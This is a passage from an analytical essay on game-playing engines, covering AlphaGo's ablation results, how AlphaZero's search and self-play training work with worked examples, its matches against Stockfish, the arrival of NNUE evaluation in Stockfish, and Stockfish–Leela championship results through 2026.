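The team also found that a single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as the average of 100 playouts in which the self-play policy network chose every move, and took 15,000 times less computation. This is roughly the expected difference, since 100 games of 150 moves require 15,000 network evaluations.

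They then ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts missing. Each version had five seconds a move on a single machine.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Value network only, with search | 1655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |
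| Playouts only, with search | 1457 |

The full version, which used both the value network and playouts, won at least 95% of its games against the others. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other because the value network approximates the result of games between strong players, while playouts give exact results for games between weak ones.

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points, but the table doesn't establish that breadth was the greater obstacle. Every version that searched had at least one way of evaluating positions, and the versions without the policy network still used simple patterns to decide which moves to explore. AlphaGo also came after playouts had solved part of the evaluation problem, so the small-board results are better evidence of which obstacle was greater.

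Extra hardware added less strength than either network. A version spread over 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs (the processors that ran the networks) gained 250 points, about half of what the value network added on a single machine.

Other tests show that better judgment does not always make a stronger engine. The team built a larger policy network and averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69% of games against the network AlphaGo used in its match. Inside AlphaGo's search, it won only 5%, presumably because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

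AlphaGo's self-play policy network was a stronger player than the one trained on human moves, but AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network guided its search. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans choose a variety of promising moves, while self-play training favours a single best one. A search needs good alternatives to compare, so a policy that plays well without search may be too narrow to guide one.

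### The matches and the comparison with Deep Blue

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 the larger version, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion. It won all five formal games, while Fan Hui won two of the five informal games they played at a faster pace. David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

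According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It made up for this by choosing positions more intelligently and evaluating them more precisely, an approach they thought was perhaps closer to how humans play.

The comparison makes AlphaGo's search look slightly smaller than it was, because it appears to leave out the positions inside the playouts. One processor thread could run about 1,000 playouts a second from an empty board. If all 1,202 CPUs had matched that rate, with 150 moves per playout, AlphaGo would have passed through about 180 million positions a second, more than Deep Blue's average. The real number was probably lower, and AlphaGo did not evaluate those positions individually. Each network evaluation also took far more computation than a traditional evaluation function, so AlphaGo still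 used a lot of computation even though it selected fewer positions to evaluate.

Hsu's forecast was right about the date, since the victory over Lee came eight and a half years after his article, but wrong about the method. He had expected a machine that examined a million times as many positions as Deep Blue, whereas AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer than Deep Blue. AlphaGo's success doesn't prove that his machine would have failed. Google Research's *AlphaGo* says that brute-force methods "don't have a chance in Go", but it is referring to building a tree of all possible sequences of moves, which Hsu never proposed. He did not foresee that a program could do much of the work of evaluation before the match, by playing millions of games against itself.

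## How does AlphaZero acquire and use its judgment?

AlphaZero uses neither human games nor playouts. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and playouts supplied half of its evaluation. AlphaZero's method comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network learns during training from examples that the search produces, and it guides the search during a match.

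### Choosing one move

AlphaZero has one network instead of AlphaGo's two. For chess, its input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 × 8 squares. Most mark where each type of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it. Others record facts the board doesn't show, such as castling rights. The input includes no piece values and none of the features Deep Blue's team wrote by hand.

For a position s, the network returns a policy and a value, (p, v) = f(s). The policy assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value is from the point of view of the player to move.

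AlphaZero then grows a search tree much as AlphaGo did, but without playouts. At each position s in the tree, it picks the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

As in AlphaGo, Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, and N(s,a) is its number of visits. N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves in s, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. Each simulation ends at a new position, which the network evaluates once. The program passes this value back along the path, reversing its sign at each ply because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

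When the simulations are over, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. Suppose that a search has made 100 visits so far and c is 1.5. Two of the moves stand as follows:

| | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 71 = 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Move B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.15 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

The program examines B next. The network gave A six times B's probability, so A started with six times the bonus and received most of the early visits. But those visits have used up most of A's bonus, while B's few visits have returned slightly better values.

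If the next visit to B finds a strong reply and returns −0.8, B's average falls to about −0.01 and the program goes back to A. If B's average instead stays at 0.15 and the other moves look clearly worse, the program visits B 13 times in a row before returning to A. With the same averages, A would still lead by about 410 visits to 365 after 800 simulations, and B would overtake it at around 950. The network's initial estimate of each move therefore matters less as the search gets longer.

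(AlphaZero's real constant was a little lower. Matthew Lai, one of its developers, quoted the published settings in a 2018 forum thread, *Alphazero news*, and they start c at 1.25. B would still come next in this example.)

The search usually corrects the network's evaluation of a position by using the same network's evaluations of later positions, which are often easier to judge. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. The network may miss the danger at first but detect it once the reply is on the board. If the network makes the same mistake in the later positions, the search will not correct it unless it goes deep enough to reach the consequences.

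*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) illustrates AlphaZero's search in a game against the alpha-beta engine Stockfish, with snapshots of the tree after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million. On its 30th move, AlphaZero considered advancing a pawn to c6 but eventually advanced another to d5. At AlphaZero's average of 60,000 positions a second, a million simulations take about 17 seconds.

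AlphaZero's search also averages the evaluations of the positions it visits, whereas alpha-beta uses minimax. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network, which can badly misjudge an occasional position. Suppose a move allows 30 replies that all leave the game even, but the network wrongly evaluates one of them as nearly winning for the opponent. Minimax scores the move by the reply rated best for the opponent, so that error becomes the move's score. AlphaZero would also visit that reply often, but each visit evaluates a new position beyond it. If the network evaluates those positions correctly, the average moves back towards an even score.

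### One training cycle

The network starts with random parameters, so its first policies and values are meaningless. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself, with a full search before every move. For each position s it records π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. When the game ends, it also records the result z for the player who was to move.
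2. A training program adjusts the network's parameters so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
3. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

The second step minimises a loss function, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value, v. If v is 0.3, the term is 0.49 after a win, 0.09 after a draw and 1.69 after a loss. One game is weak evidence about a position, but over many similar positions the term is smallest on average when v equals the average result. If such positions led to 50% wins, 30% draws and 20% losses, the best prediction would be 0.3.

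The second term trains the policy to imitate the search. In the earlier example, after 800 simulations, A has about 52% of the visits, B 45% and all other moves together 3%. The network had given them 60%, 10% and 30%. With natural logarithms, and counting the other moves as one, the term is 1.34. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares. Training on this position therefore pushes B's probability up from 10% towards 45%, even though A still had the most visits.

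The third term is the sum of the squares of the network's parameters, θ, multiplied by a small constant k. It discourages large parameters, which helps keep the network from memorising its examples.

Each training step uses 4,096 positions, so a single search changes the network only slightly. Over many steps, the network learns to produce immediately roughly the same move preferences that previously took 800 simulations. The next search can start from those preferences and improve on them. Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero paper describes this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well a way of playing does and improving it.

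If the network gave a good move almost no probability, the search might never try it, and the network would then learn to ignore it. To prevent this, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root of the search during training, with a weight of 25%. In a position with 30 legal moves, the noise contributes an average of 0.8 percentage points to each move's probability. The search can still reject a bad move after trying it.

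### AlphaGo Zero and its precursors

AlphaGo Zero ran this cycle in Go with 1,600 simulations per move. It played 4.9 million games in about three days, starting with random moves. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours its play took account of life and death, influence and territory. It took much longer to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although human players learn them early.

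AlphaZero changed some details of AlphaGo Zero's method. AlphaGo Zero let a new network take over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far, while AlphaZero updates a single network continually. AlphaZero also stopped training on rotated and reflected boards, because pawns in chess move in only one direction. And because chess games are often drawn, it predicts the average result instead of the probability of winning.

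DeepMind had already taken a step towards the cycle with the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. That version's value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played with search, whereas the version that beat Fan Hui had used games played by the policy network alone. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed the full cycle independently and published it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a few months before AlphaGo Zero. They compared the network to intuition and the search to deliberate reasoning.

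Their experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They first trained a network to imitate a playout-based search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on about 400,000 example positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, using a single evaluation per move and no search. The search it played against relied on random playouts, so it was probably easier to match than one with a good evaluation.

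Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the original, though it ran at half the speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search won only 56%. The judgment the network learned by imitating the search therefore improved the search far more than extra time did.

They also tested what the network should imitate. One version learned only which move the search had chosen, and the other learned what share of the search's visits each move received. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. The shares show when two moves are about equally good, so training penalizes the network only a little for preferring the worse one. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also imitate the shares.

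### The search that went into training

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours of training, running 800 simulations for each move. According to the final paper, 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for running neural networks) played the games, and 16 newer ones adjusted the network.

Each search took about 40 milliseconds, running at 20,000 simulations a second. If each of the 5,000 TPUs ran one search at a time, the system ran 100 million simulations a second, or about 3.2 trillion in nine hours. That is around 92 plies per game, a plausible length for chess, so the estimate is probably roughly right. Braun's much smaller replication ran an estimated 100 billion simulations.

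AlphaZero searches slowly in a match, but it searched nearly as fast as Deep Blue while acquiring its judgment. At its match speed, the same amount of search would have taken about 20 months.

Deep Blue used search to choose moves, and its evaluation function stayed the same. AlphaZero also used each training search to improve its network, which it then used in every later game. This is why it could examine so few positions in a match. Comparing the two programs only by their search speed during a match leaves out the training searches, which make up most of the search behind AlphaZero's moves.

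*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested how search helps during training by removing it from parts of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that has to learn how its moves change the game. The study used eight tasks, including small-board Go, and scored each version from 0% (an untrained program) to 100% (the full program). The three versions below did not search when tested.

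| Use of search in training | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead, for learning targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search for learning targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing training moves, one step for targets | 66.7% |

Search therefore gave the network better moves to imitate and produced more useful games to learn from. Most of the tasks were video games or simulated control problems, so the percentages may not hold for chess or full-board Go.

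During a match, we can change AlphaZero's search speed or its judgment without changing the other, so we can test their effects separately. But AlphaZero learned its judgment largely from earlier search, so faster search during training can produce better judgment later. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that speed and judgment are independent routes to superhuman play.

### Other sources of judgment

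AlphaZero's judgment is partly stored search, but it also comes from game results. Its value estimates are trained on these results, which the rules determine and which are almost the only reliable information at the start of training. The network is random at that point, so a search mostly compares meaningless numbers, except where a simulation happens to reach the end of a game. Search becomes useful only as training on results gradually gives the values meaning. But search also chooses the moves that lead to those results, so the network learns to predict how games end between players who search.

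The design of the network also matters. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games from AlphaGo Zero and compared how well they played using the same search algorithm. A newer design, in which each block of layers adds a correction to the output of the previous one, improved play by more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value in one network added about 600 more, partly because it ran faster. Since all four networks learned from the same games, and so from the same amount of search, the difference came from how well each network generalised and how quickly it ran.

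A network can also learn from people. Silver and colleagues trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games. It played better than the self-taught network at first, and it remained better at predicting professional players' moves, getting 54% right against 49%. But the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours and was better at predicting who would win professional games. Human games can thus supply good judgment without machine search, though self-play with search took the program further in this experiment. Human games also reflect some search, because the players calculate ahead.

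The most direct challenge to the need for search in training comes from Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. Their program has a value network but no policy and builds no search tree. In each position it looks at every legal move once, and trains the network to match the value of the best one:

target for s = the highest value of −V(s′), over all positions s′ that are one move away

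If a move ends the game, AlphaZero uses the actual result. It usually plays the best move it finds, with some random moves for variety.

The team compared this simpler program with their own version of AlphaZero in Connect Four and on a 7 × 7 Hex board, where perfect solvers could check every answer. In both games, the simpler program learned more accurate values from the same number of training examples and with much less computation. The two programs then played each other. AlphaZero ran 512 simulations per move, while the simpler program needed at most 7 network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. On a scale from −1 to +1, the simpler program scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex.

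Each update looks only one move ahead, but the effect accumulates over training because each successive update carries information from the end of the game back one ply further. In a game of at most h plies, h rounds of an exact version of the method find the correct value of every position, as a complete minimax search would.

In the larger games of Othello and small-board Go, the simple player fell behind MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program that ran 200 simulations per move. Yet when Boige and colleagues put their learned values into MiniZero's search, it became stronger. They suggest that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning useful values. They have not tried the method on chess or full-board Go, so nobody yet knows whether AlphaZero could have acquired its judgment without its trillions of simulations.

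## What happened when the two kinds of engine met, and when they were combined?

AlphaZero played Stockfish, an open-source program that then had the same general design as Deep Blue, which AlphaZero never played. Both programs used an alpha-beta search with a handwritten evaluation function, and Silver and colleagues describe their architectures as very similar. Stockfish had won the 2016 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running contest between chess programs.

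Stockfish is an imperfect stand-in for a brute-force engine like Deep Blue. It is far stronger, and it is further from pure brute force because it discards many unpromising moves that Deep Blue would have searched. In its main match against AlphaZero, it examined 60 million positions a second, about half of Deep Blue's average in 1997.

### The matches of 2017 and 2018

DeepMind announced the first result in December 2017. In 100 games against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points.

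Computer chess enthusiasts accepted the scientific achievement but thought DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) lists three complaints: Stockfish had too little memory, ran on an unusual number of processor cores, and had to spend exactly one minute on every move.

The complaint about memory concerns a table in which Stockfish stores the results of positions it has already searched. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so looking up an old result saves a lot of work. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero*, the table had one gibibyte of memory for 64 parallel search threads. If each entry took ten bytes, the table could hold about 107 million positions, and Stockfish could examine that many in about two seconds. The fixed minute per move also hurt Stockfish, which normally saves time on obvious moves and uses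 it on difficult ones.

DeepMind met most of these objections in the final paper, published a year later. Stockfish ran with the settings from its 2016 TCEC final, managed its own time, and could look up the correct result of any position with six or fewer pieces.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
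| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's position table | 1 GiB | 32 GiB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |

AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. The drop is probably too large to be luck, so the critics seem to have been right that the conditions mattered. Some of the drop may instead come from the longer games, which give both programs time to avoid mistakes. Any critics who thought fair conditions would reverse the result were wrong.

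Silver and colleagues also ran shorter matches to check that AlphaZero had not only found a few openings that Stockfish played badly. AlphaZero won the matches that started from each of 12 common human openings and from the openings of the 2016 TCEC final. It also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. It did worst as Black in the TCEC openings, many of which both programs evaluated as unbalanced.

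The objection about hardware was harder to answer. AlphaZero ran its network on four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use, and the network would run very slowly on Stockfish's processors. DeepMind gave each program the hardware it was designed for, which is reasonable for a contest, but the programs therefore differed in computing power as well as in method.

### Playing with less time

The team then reduced AlphaZero's thinking time and kept Stockfish's the same. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, when Stockfish was examining about 10,000 positions for each of AlphaZero's. McGourty reports that Stockfish did better when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time. The break-even point was therefore between about 10,000 and 30,000 positions to one.

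AlphaZero did even better in shogi, or Japanese chess, which has a larger board and lets players put captured pieces back into the game as their own. Its opponent was Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, an alpha-beta program that examined 25 million positions a second. With equal time, AlphaZero won 91.2% of the games. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, it won 46%, although Elmo examined about 40,000 positions for each one AlphaZero did.

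So a program with better judgment can manage with far fewer positions, which supports the substitution part of the claim. The same results show how much AlphaZero depended on its search. Cutting its time by a factor of a hundred in shogi lowered its strength by roughly 430 Elo points, if the percentages are treated as scores.

AlphaZero also searched more positions than the comparison with Stockfish suggests. It used a twentieth of its remaining time on each move, so with three hours on the clock its first move took nine minutes. At 60,000 positions a second, it examined about 32 million positions in that time. Even with a tenth of the time, it would have examined 3 million. A graphic in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives tens of thousands of positions per decision, compared with hundreds for a human grandmaster, but AlphaZero examined tens of thousands in one second.

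Silver and colleagues write only that AlphaZero "may" compensate for its lower speed by concentrating on the most promising lines. AlphaZero's policy chose better moves to examine, but its evaluations of the resulting positions may also have been more accurate. The matches could not settle this because nobody played them with either the policy or the evaluation removed.

### Counting arithmetic instead of positions

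Positions per second is a poor way to compare the speed of these programs, because they do different amounts of work on each position. A Deep Blue chip added up the values of some features, while AlphaZero ran a large neural network.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, put one evaluation by AlphaZero's network at 1.77 billion operations. For Deep Blue, Hsu multiplied his estimate of up to 40,000 ordinary computer instructions per position by a sustained speed of 200 million positions a second. The totals are:

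AlphaZero: 1.77 billion × 60,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 operations a second

Deep Blue: 40,000 × 200 million = 8 × 10^12 instructions a second

Deep Blue examined 2,000 to 3,300 times as many positions as AlphaZero, depending on whether one uses Deep Blue's average speed or Hsu's higher figure. AlphaZero did about 13 times as much arithmetic as Deep Blue overall, and about 44,000 times as much per position.

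The factor of 13 is rough because it compares different units. Hsu estimated how many instructions a general-purpose computer would need to do what his chip did in about ten clock cycles. Those instructions would include comparisons, jumps and memory look-ups, whereas nearly all of the network's work is multiplying numbers and adding the results.

AlphaZero's total also depends on whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation or two. The main part of its network has 38 layers, each of which applies 256 filters to the 3 × 3 patch around every square. One layer needs 256 × 256 × 9 × 64, or about 38 million, multiplications, and all 38 need about 1.4 billion. Monroe and Chalmers's figure is close to this, so they seem to count each pair as one operation. Counting them separately would double AlphaZero's total, to about 27 times Deep Blue's.

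Stockfish's 44 cores each ran at 2.2 billion cycles a second, for a total of about 10^11 cycles a second, or about 1,600 for each position it examined. AlphaZero performed about 1,000 operations for every cycle of Stockfish's processors, while examining a thousandth as many positions. A core can do several operations in one cycle, so the difference in operations was smaller than that ratio suggests. But even with a tenth of the time, AlphaZero probably did more arithmetic than Stockfish.

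AlphaZero examined fewer positions per second than Stockfish, but it did a great deal of very fast computation on each one. The matches show that this was a better use of computation than examining more positions with a handwritten evaluation, but not that learned judgment reduces the computing power a machine needs. The team could not have made the match even simply by running Stockfish on AlphaZero's hardware, because Stockfish's alpha-beta search and handwritten rules don't consist of the large, regular multiplications that TPUs perform quickly.

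### A neural network that keeps up with a fast search

The obvious next step was to put a learned evaluation into a fast alpha-beta search, but AlphaZero's network was much too slow for that. The solution, NNUE, came from shogi. Its name reverses the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". It is a small network that the program updates after each move instead of rerunning in full.

Suppose that a network has one input for each kind of piece on each square. With 12 kinds of piece (six for each side) and 64 squares, that makes 768 inputs. An input is 1 if that piece stands on that square and 0 if it doesn't. The first layer consists of units, and each unit j adds up one weight for every piece on the board:

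h(j) = b(j) + Σ w(i, j), summed over the pieces i on the board

Here b(j) is a constant, and w(i, j) is the learned weight of input i in unit j. With 30 pieces and 256 units, computing the first layer from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions.

Now White moves a knight from g1 to f3. Only two inputs change, so the program can correct each old total:

new h(j) = old h(j) − w(knight on g1, j) + w(knight on f3, j)

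This correction takes 512 additions and subtractions, a fifteenth of the work of a full calculation, and gives exactly the same answer. A capture changes one more input, because a piece leaves the board. An alpha-beta search constantly makes and takes back moves, and to take one back the program only has to undo the correction.

The shortcut works only in the first layer. A network passes each total through a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, before the next layer uses it. After that, a change in one piece can affect every number in the later layers, so the program has to calculate those layers in full. NNUE networks therefore put most of their weights in the first layer and keep the others small.

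The same trick would save AlphaZero almost no computation. Each layer of its network combines every square with its neighbours, so the effect of a change spreads one square further in every direction with each layer. It can reach the whole board within seven layers, so a single knight move can change almost all the numbers in the remaining layers.

NNUE's non-linear rule distinguishes it from earlier fast evaluations. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) explains that most of the strongest shogi programs used a linear evaluation, which adds up a fixed weight for each feature. This is quick, but a feature always counts the same unless somebody adds another feature for its combination with others. Deep Blue's team had dealt with this by hand, multiplying the value of a rook on an open file according to where the kings had castled. A non-linear network can learn such dependencies from examples. Nasu reported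 that NNUE ran about as fast as the linear evaluation.

### From shogi to Stockfish

Nasu designed NNUE for a program that was to enter the 2018 World Computer Shogi Championship. Other programmers later adapted it to Stockfish, and in the summer of 2020 testers noticed that the new version was beating the original. The Stockfish team adopted it that August.

They trained the network to predict the evaluations that moderate-depth searches had produced for millions of positions, whereas AlphaZero had learned to evaluate positions from the results of games.

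Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the new evaluation was more than 80 Elo points stronger than the handwritten one. Each side ran on a single processor thread and had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* puts the gain at about 100 points, although the new version examined half as many positions per second as the old one.

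This is a much better experiment than AlphaZero's match because the two versions used the same kind of search, on the same hardware and with the same amount of time, and differed mainly in how they evaluated positions. The new version won while searching at half the speed, so the network's better judgment must have more than made up for the lost speed. The measured gain therefore understates how much better the evaluation was at a single position. The search had also been adjusted for years to suit the old evaluation, which probably put the network at a further disadvantage.

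At first Stockfish kept both its handwritten formula and the network. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a change in August 2020 made it use the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, and the formula otherwise. This sped the program up by as much as 10% and added about 20 Elo points. Deep Blue's chips had also skipped their slow evaluation in lopsided positions to save time.

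Stockfish 12, the first official release with NNUE, came out in September 2020. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers, 2020) reports that the new version would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. (Testers play each opening twice, with colours reversed, and count the two games as a pair.) The 130-point Elo gain reflects every change since Stockfish 11, so it doesn't measure the effect of NNUE alone.

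The Stockfish team kept the handwritten evaluation for three more years and deleted it in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. By then the team had improved the networks and adapted the rest of the program to them, so the 250-point gap probably overstates the gain from changing the evaluation alone. The deletion left the strongest alpha-beta program with no handwritten chess evaluation, three decades after Hsu and his colleagues set out to put as much chess knowledge as possible on a chip.

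Stockfish's judgment also came increasingly from the other kind of engine. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program that recreated AlphaZero's method and then went beyond it with larger and better-designed networks. Its developers began working with the Stockfish team on training, and the Stockfish team credits this collaboration for part of the improvement in Stockfish 14. The networks for Stockfish 18 could learn from more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For Stockfish 19, the team used a strong Leela network to score all of its hundreds of billions of training positions.

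Stockfish's network is far too small to copy everything in Leela's, but it can reproduce enough of Leela's judgment to be useful at very high speed. Stockfish improved by taking on some of what Leela, the slower program, had learned. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average, and it also has a learned evaluation.

### Who is winning now?

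For a while before NNUE, the two kinds of engine were about equally strong. Stockfish beat Leela by only 50.5–49.5 in the TCEC final that ended in February 2019, and it failed to win two of the next three seasons. In 2020 Leela beat Stockfish 106–94 in the final of a rival championship run by Chess.com (*Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*). Leela won 19 of the 200 games, lost 7 and drew the rest.

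Stockfish has won every TCEC season since the middle of 2020, but the results listed in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* show no sudden jump when NNUE arrived. Stockfish beat Leela 53.5–46.5 in the last final before the change and 54.5–45.5 in the first one after it. A gain of 100 rating points in very short games against an older version of Stockfish evidently came to far less in long games against Leela, though Leela had also been improving and a hundred games is a small sample. Leela lost a later final 57–43, and Leela Chess Zero's own analysis of that match gives a rating difference of 49 points with a margin of error of 49.

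Stockfish and Leela met in nine finals between August 2020 and September 2025. Across them, Stockfish won 227 games, lost 129 and drew 544, which gave it 55.4% of the points and a lead of about 38 Elo. The organisers often choose unbalanced openings, which produce more decisive games than the normal starting position would, so the lead may not be the same under other conditions. Still, the results suggest that Stockfish has been clearly stronger, by a modest margin.

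In 2026 Leela lost its place in the TCEC final to Reckless, a newcomer by Arseniy Surkov that, like Stockfish, has an NNUE evaluation. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the standings of the Season 29 Premier Division, which decides the finalists. Stockfish beat Reckless in the final, which ended in April. In the Chess.com championship that January, Leela was last of six in the semifinal, according to scores Uski posted in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*.

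| | Stockfish | Reckless | Torch | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess.com semifinal, January 2026 (52 games each) | 30 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 23 |
| TCEC Season 29 Premier Division (56 games each) | 35 | 34 | 27 | 31 |
| TCEC Season 29 final (100 games) | 59 | 41 | – | – |

Leela's ranking depends a lot on its hardware. It needs graphics processors, and the two championships provide different ones. Uski, in *Lzero is number 5. engine*, says that Leela runs about ten times as fast at TCEC, which would help explain why it came third there. He also objects to the cost. He estimates that Leela's eight graphics cards cost around €20,000, while Stockfish could play equally well on a €500 processor. That is a forum user's estimate, but it shows why there's no neutral ranking of the two designs. A tournament that gave them equal budgets might rank them differently from one that gave them equal time.

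Leela did better elsewhere. It scored 50% against Stockfish in the Premier Division, according to a commenter in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), though from only a handful of games. Another commenter there noted that Leela had done better in each of its recent finals than Reckless did in this one. In *Leela the forgotten engine*, Schröder ran 3,000 fast games in which a newer version of Leela scored 55.8% against Stockfish 17.1, a lead of about 40 Elo points. The sample is large, but it comes from one tester's setup, and Stockfish has had two major releases since. The Stockfish team measured gains of up to 46 and 44 Elo points for those releases, each against the previous version.

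Rating lists put Stockfish narrowly first. SCCT (2025), a private list, rated it 3781 in November 2025, ahead of Reckless at 3772 and PlentyChess at 3771, with margins of error of three or four points. 93% of those games were draws. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) cites a rating of 3692 for Stockfish 18, a newer and stronger version. That figure is lower only because it comes from a different rating pool.

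AlphaZero has not played any of these programs. The Stockfish team estimated in 2021 that Stockfish 14 was at least 400 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 7, released in early 2016. AlphaZero's match results put it only 52 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 8, so today's Stockfish would almost certainly beat the AlphaZero of 2018.

### Which combinations have been tried?

These engines differ mainly in whether people wrote the evaluation or a program learned it, and in whether the search is fast and wide or slow and selective.

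| | Fast alpha-beta search | Slower, selective search |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten evaluation | Deep Blue, Stockfish before NNUE | Shannon's type B and its early descendants |
| Learned evaluation | Stockfish since NNUE, Reckless | AlphaZero, Leela |

The table's columns are a simplification, since modern Stockfish also prunes heavily. A place in the top left corner also doesn't mean that an engine has no judgment. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, calls search Deep Blue's only source of strength, but its chip still beat commercial programs when slowed to their speed, which is good evidence against that claim.

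The match between AlphaZero and the old Stockfish, which are in opposite corners of the table, is the most famous comparison but the least useful for explaining the result, because the engines differed in search, evaluation and hardware. Replacing only Stockfish's evaluation, a move within one column, gives the clearest evidence that learned judgment helps a fast engine.

Comparing today's Stockfish with Leela doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Leela's network is much larger, even though both programs have learned evaluations and Stockfish is trained on positions scored by Leela. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a network with 190 million parameters that Leela used in a championship game. Stockfish runs its small network hundreds of millions of times a second, while Leela runs its large one far less often. The two were nearly equal over 900 games, which suggests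 that programs can divide their computation between search and judgment in very different ways and still play at a similar level.

A cleaner test of search would use the same network in both engines. Ceres, which one of Leela's contributors released at the end of 2020, allows this because it is a separately written engine that runs Leela's networks, as the Leela Chess Zero blog announced. But Ceres, like Leela, searches selectively, so comparing them can show only how much the details of selective search matter.

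None of the strong modern engines in these matches combined Monte Carlo tree search with a handwritten evaluation. Before AlphaZero, many researchers believed that alpha-beta was simply better than Monte Carlo tree search for chess. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero's success calls this into question. It does show that Monte Carlo tree search can work very well when a strong network guides it, but it doesn't show how well the same search would do with Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation. Testing that would also require a handwritten substitute for AlphaZero's policy, because the search depends on move probabilities that an ordinary evaluation function doesn't provide. Stockfish's NNUE doesn't provide them either.

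AlphaZero's network is too slow for a plain alpha-beta search. At 60,000 evaluations a second, even a minimal 12-ply search of 3.7 billion positions would take about 17 hours per move. Modern pruning would reduce that a great deal, but the calculation shows why programmers can't freely mix parts from the two kinds of engine. A search that examines millions of positions a second only works with a very fast evaluation, so a slower one like AlphaZero's has to be paired with a more selective search.

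## How well do the networks play without any search?

An engine like AlphaZero can play with its search switched off, because its network outputs a recommended move before the search begins. AlphaGo's self-play policy network had already beaten an amateur-level program this way. Testing later, much stronger networks the same way shows how well an engine can play on learned judgment alone.

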